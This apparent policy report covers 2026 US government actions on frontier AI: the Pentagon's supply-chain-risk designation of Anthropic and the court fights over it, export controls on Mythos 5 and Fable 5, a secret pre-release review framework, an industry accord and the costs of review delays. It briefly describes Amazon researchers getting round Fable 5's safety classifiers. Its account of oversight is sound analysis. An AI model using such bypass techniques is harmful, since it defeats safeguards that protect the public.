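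The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Voters can remove a president who orders a bad operation, but they have no such power over a chief executive. Commanders also need to know before an operation starts that their tools will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but officials could reasonably wonder whether it would object to a later one.

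Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI staying in the system while keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

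Anthropic had a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer often knows better than its customers where a product fails, and can sensibly refuse to sell it for a job it cannot do safely. But a company's opinion carries no special authority on whether the government should be able to analyse data on Americans in bulk, which is a political question.

The objection to a supplier's veto is serious when the military depends on a product it cannot replace quickly. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, so it did depend on Claude to some extent. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If the Pentagon could replace Anthropic within six months, the company's veto would last six months at most.

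### From a deadline to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can bar its products from government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the government to use and the second that the government could not do without it.

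Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and others had six months to phase it out. He called the company "radical left" and "woke". Hegseth then announced the designation, accused Anthropic of arrogance and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban covered the cloud companies that rent computers to Anthropic.

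Lin found that eight agencies outside the Pentagon ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's products, most within hours. One was the housing regulator that controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it had no part in the dispute over weapons.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safety terms were "safety theater". Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". By 1 May the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems.

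### Two statutes and two courts

Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk. Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress wrote the first in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers could slip faulty or malicious components into military systems. The second, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, defines risk more broadly. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and it got opposite results.

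| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
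| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did they have to hear Anthropic first? | Yes | No, because they needed to act quickly |

In San Francisco, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and made most of the block permanent in August. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert attacks and saw no connection between those and a company that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. The four-page assessment was dated the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. The law also requires officials to tell Congress which milder measures they considered, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any.

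Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested every new version first. The government then stopped relying on Michael's claim and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left only its distrust of Anthropic, which it based partly on the company's statements to the press.

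Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing, in breach of the Fifth. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commerce with the company and admitted that no statute allowed it. But Lin rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another supplier.

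The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military purchases during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of them suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify excluding it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

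In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude not to do certain things counts as manipulating a product under the 2018 law, even if Anthropic means well. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he also reasoned that the Pentagon could choose a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. The majority found no retaliation and attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety for years.

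Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee like the other two judges, dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts, because the words around it describe sabotage and malice. In her view, the majority had let officials designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction they dislike.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Katsas accepted that the 2010 law requires bad intent and said he did not dispute Lin's conclusion about it. The courts also looked at different stages, since Anthropic shapes Claude during training but has no control over it after delivery. They disagree about motive, and each seems to be right about part of the government's conduct. The contract dispute alone would probably have led the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but it does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop as well, or why Hegseth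 tried to ban the company's private trade.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument was that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Unless the court takes the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Other agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may still use it elsewhere.

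### What the dispute cost

The government's business was worth little to Anthropic. Its contract, of up to $200 million over two years, was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of the company's annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. The greater danger was losing other customers. Before Lin's first ruling, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

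By May Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $47 billion, more than three times the February figure. Judge Lin gave this growth little weight as evidence, because her order had been blocking the widest measures since March. But Anthropic grew quickly even though no court suspended the narrower ban under the 2018 law. A frontier developer can evidently survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but it is unknown whether one could survive losing every company that sells to the Pentagon.

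The publicity probably made Anthropic more popular. On 28 February, the day after the ban, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and Harris and Cho cite reports of users deleting ChatGPT after OpenAI made its deal. A one-day ranking is weak evidence of lasting use, but it suggests that the government could not count on the public to share its view of the company.

Some defence contractors dropped Claude, and others waited to see who would win the dispute. Anthropic told customers that the supply chain risk designation covered only work done directly for the Pentagon. Justice Department lawyers went further in the California case, saying that a contractor could use Claude as a general tool for writing military software without breaching the designation under the 2010 law, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

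The scope of the 2018 law's ban is less clear, because it covers anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. That might include a payroll or recruitment program that uses Claude. Some contractors may find it cheaper to remove all of Anthropic's products than to work out which uses are banned. The government can therefore do a company more commercial damage than the law prescribes if it leaves the scope of a ban unclear.

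Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February order and the designation, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. It added that it could again face measures like the export controls imposed on two of its models in June. SpaceX had also warned in its filing that poor relations with federal agencies could hurt it, but Anthropic's warning covered commercial customers and partners as well. Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the Pentagon among the risks in the company's filing, published on 26 October.

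The effect on other developers is harder to measure. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees at AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. The eight companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon by May may have accepted its terms out of fear or because they had no objection to them.

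### What failed

The contract worked fairly well. It let both sides work together on secret projects for almost two years, and either could have left when they disagreed. But it was a poor way to settle general questions about war or privacy, because Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude. Once the Pentagon had other suppliers on its classified networks, Anthropic could keep Claude out of the disputed uses but could not prevent them. A later chief executive could also drop the limits without asking anyone.

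The penalty was the worst failure. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and moved to another supplier with Anthropic's help. The government argued that this would not have kept Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules seem to deal with that problem. The rest of the punishment had little to do with military security. Officials announced it before making any findings and aimed it at customers who had nothing to do with weapons. In the weeks before Lin stepped in, Anthropic's access to much of its market depended on whether officials approved of its attitude, which brought it close to being a politicised company without being a utility.

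The dispute began because Congress has not passed a statute specifically on the disputed uses, which are fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk. A clause allowing all lawful uses therefore gives no more protection than older laws do. Clear laws would have given Anthropic less reason to write its own rules, and the Pentagon a better response to them.

Clear rules would not have stopped Hegseth from punishing a company that annoyed him, though. Preventing that would take a narrower definition of supply-chain risk, along the lines of Henderson's dissent. National Law Review warns that under the majority's reading, the government could designate a software company a supply-chain risk because the company can cut off an agency that does not pay its bills.

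## What happened when officials began to decide on model releases?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what one customer could do with Claude. In the spring of 2026, officials took up the larger question of whether a developer could offer a new model to anyone at all.

### Mythos and the change of policy

The Trump administration at first stayed out of model releases. In January 2025 the president told officials to end the Biden administration's regulation of advanced models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, his action plan that July treated AI as a race, mainly with China, that America would win by leaving companies alone. The Commerce Department also dropped a Biden rule that would have put export controls on model weights.

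Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, made that position hard to keep. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them, which could help a hospital repair its systems or a criminal shut the hospital down. Anthropic gave it only to chosen organisations, but no law obliged the next developer to be as careful.

Officials disagreed about how far to go. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump scrapped it in May. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites press reports that David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, persuaded him to hold it back, then dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. Trump signed the voluntary 30-day version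 on 2 June.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category of "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models belong in it, using classified tests of their ability to attack or defend computers. A model that was useless for hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside. Developers can then take up to three voluntary steps:

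- They can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies.
- They can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- They can work with officials to choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order's 30-day period runs before a model's release to the partners, although news reports often described it as a review before public release, and that the order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with the partners. The order also gives no criteria for choosing them. A company with early access to a model like Mythos can repair its software before its rivals can, so being chosen is worth money.

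Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This covers only the powers in that section, and elsewhere the order leaves each department's existing legal authority untouched. Critics later accused the administration of contradicting its own order. It did contradict the spirit of the order, but the text had left the Commerce Department free to act under other laws.

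The arrangements for testing were weak from the start. The order relied on existing budgets. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three bodies responsible for the framework, had lost a third of its staff, the Brennan Center notes. Within days, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving the centre's role.

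### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

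The order let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the service. A customer logging in from Chicago might be a Canadian on a work visa. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It switched off both models for everyone.

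The two sides gave different accounts of the cause, though they agreed that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and that the government had heard about it. Sacks said that the method made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that had turned up a few minor faults that were already known.

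Anthropic later published tests that support its version. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

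Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic's foreign staff could work on it again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

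In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. It offered the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that he set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal.

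### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau has sent many of these letters to chipmakers about sales to China. They take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs.

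The department cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos's abilities give officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it finds no precedent for applying a rule about particular countries to every foreign person in the world.

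In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal authority plausible and distinguishes three things officials might have meant to control.

| What officials control | Fit with export law | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign staff who work with them |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, because information needed to develop or use a controlled item can count as technology | Foreign users who receive such answers |
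| Any use of the model | Weak, because remote use of software has not normally counted as an export | Every foreign user |

Lutnick chose the broadest of these. A foreign customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, while the model stays on its server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export if the technology or source code was not transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be hard to explain if the bureau already had that power.

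The government's best response is that if a competitor can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation, then selling those answers gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out in reply that export rules treat releasing source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but not releasing the machine-readable version, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from that version to the source code. The comparison with ordinary software is useful but not decisive, because working backwards from a finished program is slow, whereas the September advisory on Chinese companies described distillation on an industrial scale.

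Even if distillation counted, it would justify limiting customers who ask enormous numbers of questions, but not cutting off a Canadian who uses Fable 5 to write contracts.

### What a judge could do about it

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, became the first to sue. Its lawyers argued that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", as quoted by War on the Rocks. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, so there was little left for a judge to block.

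A suit of this kind is hard to win even while the controls are in force. Companies usually challenge an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down a decision as arbitrary, but Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that review. A company can still argue that officials acted wholly outside their powers. The Supreme Court made that argument very difficult in 2025, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, by requiring that the agency have done something a statute specifically prohibits. Lutnick's broad reading of "export" may be wrong without breaking any specific prohibition, so a court could doubt it and still leave his order standing.

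Constitutional claims remain open. In the 1990s the EFF, a digital rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software and helped to establish that computer code is speech. It argues that controls on AI models raise the same concerns. When officials require permission before people can speak, courts normally demand clear standards, a prompt decision and quick access to a judge. Lutnick's directive ran "until further notice" and set no standard for granting a licence.

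The government could answer that it was restricting a hacking tool rather than anyone's ideas. That argument is reasonable for a model's ability to attack a network but poor for the rest of what Fable 5 did. No court has settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers.

The Cato Institute goes too far in saying that a company in this position cannot turn to the courts. Anthropic won a First Amendment ruling against the government in August over the Pentagon's ban. But that case took five months to reach a final judgment, while the export controls lasted 18 days.

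### GPT-5.6 and the framework that nobody published

On 26 June, the day Lutnick let some customers use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for the limited release after OpenAI showed them the model. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the limit as short-term. On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

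There are no reports that officials used legal power over GPT-5.6. They did not need to, because OpenAI had just seen its closest rival lose its best product. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026).

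The administration finished its testing framework around the order's August deadline. On 4 August it described the framework to a group of companies at the White House and told them the framework would not be made public. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies left out of the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

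Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports some leaked details of the framework. It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials want models close to their finished form, and a mix of officials rather than a single agency will run the review. During the review the model sits in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees may have limited access to it. Limiting their access addresses what companies do with a model before they sell it, which most earlier proposals ignored.

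Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval. The framework would also leave out the downloadable Chinese models that worry Washington most.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which reveal the framework "very partly", as Marcus (2026) puts it in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November the National Cyber Director's office declined to release key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

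Secrecy about the tests is easy to defend, because a published list of hacking tasks would show attackers what the NSA considers dangerous and let developers train their models to pass. Neither reason applies to the threshold for review, the deadline for an answer, the official who decides or the way a company can object, so a government can publish all of those.

| Model | What officials did | How access widened |
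|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Required a licence for foreign nationals from 12 June | Named partners from 26 June, controls lifted on 30 June |
| Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign nationals from 12 June | Returned to the public on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch on 26 June | Approval for a broad launch reported on 8 July |
| Astra | Reviewed the model after OpenAI submitted it | Altman called the process "productive", with no published result |

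Altman described the Astra review in September, when the model was new. CBS News notes that companies do not have to say whether a review took place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what, if anything, officials asked for before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 later in the autumn.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

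- Internal controls watch a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Companies already check their accounts in much this way. But public companies' auditors work to published standards, a regulator inspects the large audit firms, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has none of these safeguards and leaves the companies to meet regularly and write the standards themselves, though it says turning the measures into law "may make sense" later.

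Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it could also acquire some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes self-regulation in principle but finds several questions unresolved. Londono also objects that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether a company has kept its word.

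Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The Force has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

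The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force has asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks and that it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and ways round their safeguards. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification.

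Kupor has suggested a stronger role. He told CNBC that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, and that officials should be able to verify audits and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Without a statute, the Force would have to rely on the powers of its members' departments for either.

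### The case for acting first

An official who hears that a new model capable of hacking may have faulty safeguards cannot wait a year for a rule-making. The official can restore access within days if the warning is wrong, but if it is right and nobody acts, attackers may get into networks that defenders will spend months cleaning. This argument justifies stopping a release before all the facts are in, and Anthropic accepts part of it. Amodei had proposed days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that third-party testers found too risky.

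How much a restriction protects the public depends on what else attackers can use. Suppose a model's hacking ability creates a 2 per cent chance of an attack costing $50 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. Withdrawing the model avoids that loss only if attackers cannot do the same thing with other tools. If Anthropic's tests are right, they could have done so with several models on sale at the time, at least one of them Chinese.

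Officials also gave more than one reason, and each would have called for a different remedy.

- If the worry was Amazon's technique, Anthropic needed to fix a classifier. It did so within about two weeks.
- An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays this remark, and it is a sensible reason to delay every model of similar ability, not just Anthropic's.
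- Another report held that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* cautions that this comes from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it. If it was true, the obvious response was to check who had access to Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

The second reason is the best one. Defenders need time to repair software before attackers get a tool like Mythos, and the order's system of trusted partners exists to give them that time. But this was a reason to act before the release on 9 June. Anthropic reports that the government was among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes an emergency on 12 June hard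 to explain, although other agencies may have known something that CAISI did not.

Kessler told Congress that the letter reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, because the rules did not require it. Skipping that review is defensible for the first few hours but harder to defend for the following two weeks, when officials could have consulted those departments while the controls stayed in place.

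### Is this licensing?

Under de facto licensing, a company in practice needs official approval to release a model, though no law requires it. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues from the left that such a system now exists, and Adam Thierer makes the same charge from the libertarian side. Conner concedes that no single step created it and that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. He objects to the combination of a secret framework, hand-picked partners and a president known for punishing opponents. He imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing its Democratic counterpart. He offers no evidence that officials have done anything like this, but nothing in the order would stop them.

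The charge fits the biggest developers well. After June, OpenAI held back a model at officials' request and announced a wide release only with their consent. According to VandeHei's account of the cryptography dispute, the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. The charge doesn't describe small companies or open-weight developers well, because the framework seems to ignore them.

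The arrangement is in one way worse for a developer than a licence would be. A company can show a licence to customers and investors, and an agency that wants to revoke it usually has to give reasons. Anthropic had a promise from Lutnick that he could withdraw whenever he judged that circumstances had changed. Its customers had even less assurance, since they had no part in the private negotiations.

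The voluntary system may still suit the largest companies. Just Security argues that firms confident of their access to the White House can gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from a general law, while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI has argued for mandatory evaluations and Anthropic for a statute, which suggests that they don't prefer private deals. But both also helped to shape the voluntary process, and neither has published what it learned about the framework.

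### Was the June directive political?

Many people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic again, and some facts support them. Hegseth, who had tried to ban the company's trade with military contractors in February, celebrated the export controls and wrote that they proved he was right to have "kicked" Anthropic out of the Pentagon. In April, the White House had pushed out the CAISI director, a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials believed the feud was the reason. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

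None of this shows why Lutnick signed the letter. Hegseth welcomed a decision that another department had made. The officials who linked the April dismissal to the feud were giving their opinion of a different event. Spencer Fane's lawyers saw significance in Lutnick addressing his final letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, but he could as easily have done so out of tact.

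Other facts suggest that the government was not seeking revenge. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and rents it computers, so it stood to lose if Fable 5 disappeared. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only target. Officials could have kept Fable 5 off the market much longer, but they lifted the controls after 18 days in exchange for a technical fix and promises about security, with no reported demand that the company drop its limits on military use.

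Cooperation may explain why officials treated the two companies differently. OpenAI agreed to a polite request to wait, while Anthropic, by Sacks's account, refused and received an order. The Cato Institute reports that Michael has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cooperating can mean fixing a dangerous flaw when asked, which most people would want a company to do, but it can also mean agreeing with the administration. Michael spent the winter trying to get Anthropic to drop its contract terms.

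The evidence of a political motive is much weaker for June than for February, when officials publicly attacked the company's opinions and agencies with no security role joined in. The June evidence points to haste and to bad relations that made a compromise harder. Lutnick could have settled much of the argument by publishing the risk assessment that Kessler said the government had made.

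## What does delay cost, and is speed worth having?

The restrictions of June 2026 kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days and GPT-5.6 away from most customers for 12. How much this delay mattered depends on how quickly AI improves. The most widely quoted measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for the developers. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. By November the best public models had time horizons of about 27 hours on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

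### How far to trust the measure

METR treated the time people need for each task as exactly known, although few or no people succeeded on some tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's testers differed from typical experts as much as one tester differs from another, an estimated horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62 hours.

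The trend's implications for ordinary work are less clear. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside OpenAI and Google is far messier than METR's tasks, and that the gap between the two is widening.

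OpenAI's own figures partly support him. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those tasks are much shorter than 27 hours, but the success rate was 23 per cent in March, so success on messy work also doubled in seven months.

### What a review costs

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 109.6 days, so in d days the task length grows by a factor of 2^(d/109.6).

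| Delay | Example | Growth in task length during the delay | How far the public's best model falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | GPT-5.6's limited launch | 8 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 19 days | Fable 5's absence | 13 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 30 days | The longest review under Executive Order 14409 | 21 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 90 days | The testing period in the draft order that Trump scrapped | 77 per cent | 43 per cent |

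If the doubling time is wrong by 10 per cent in either direction, a 30-day delay means losing between 19 and 23 per cent of growth. A review adds less than 30 days of delay where it overlaps with tests the developer would run anyway. It can also add more, because the public may wait longer than trusted partners do.

These percentages do not add up from model to model if the review length is fixed. They look alarming partly because people tend to imagine that they do. Suppose the developers' best model can handle tasks of length H today and will handle tasks of length H × 2^(t/3.6) after t months. If every model waits L months for review, the public's best model will then handle tasks of length H × 2^((t − L)/3.6). That length is shorter by the same factor, 2^(L/3.6), whether t is one month or five years.

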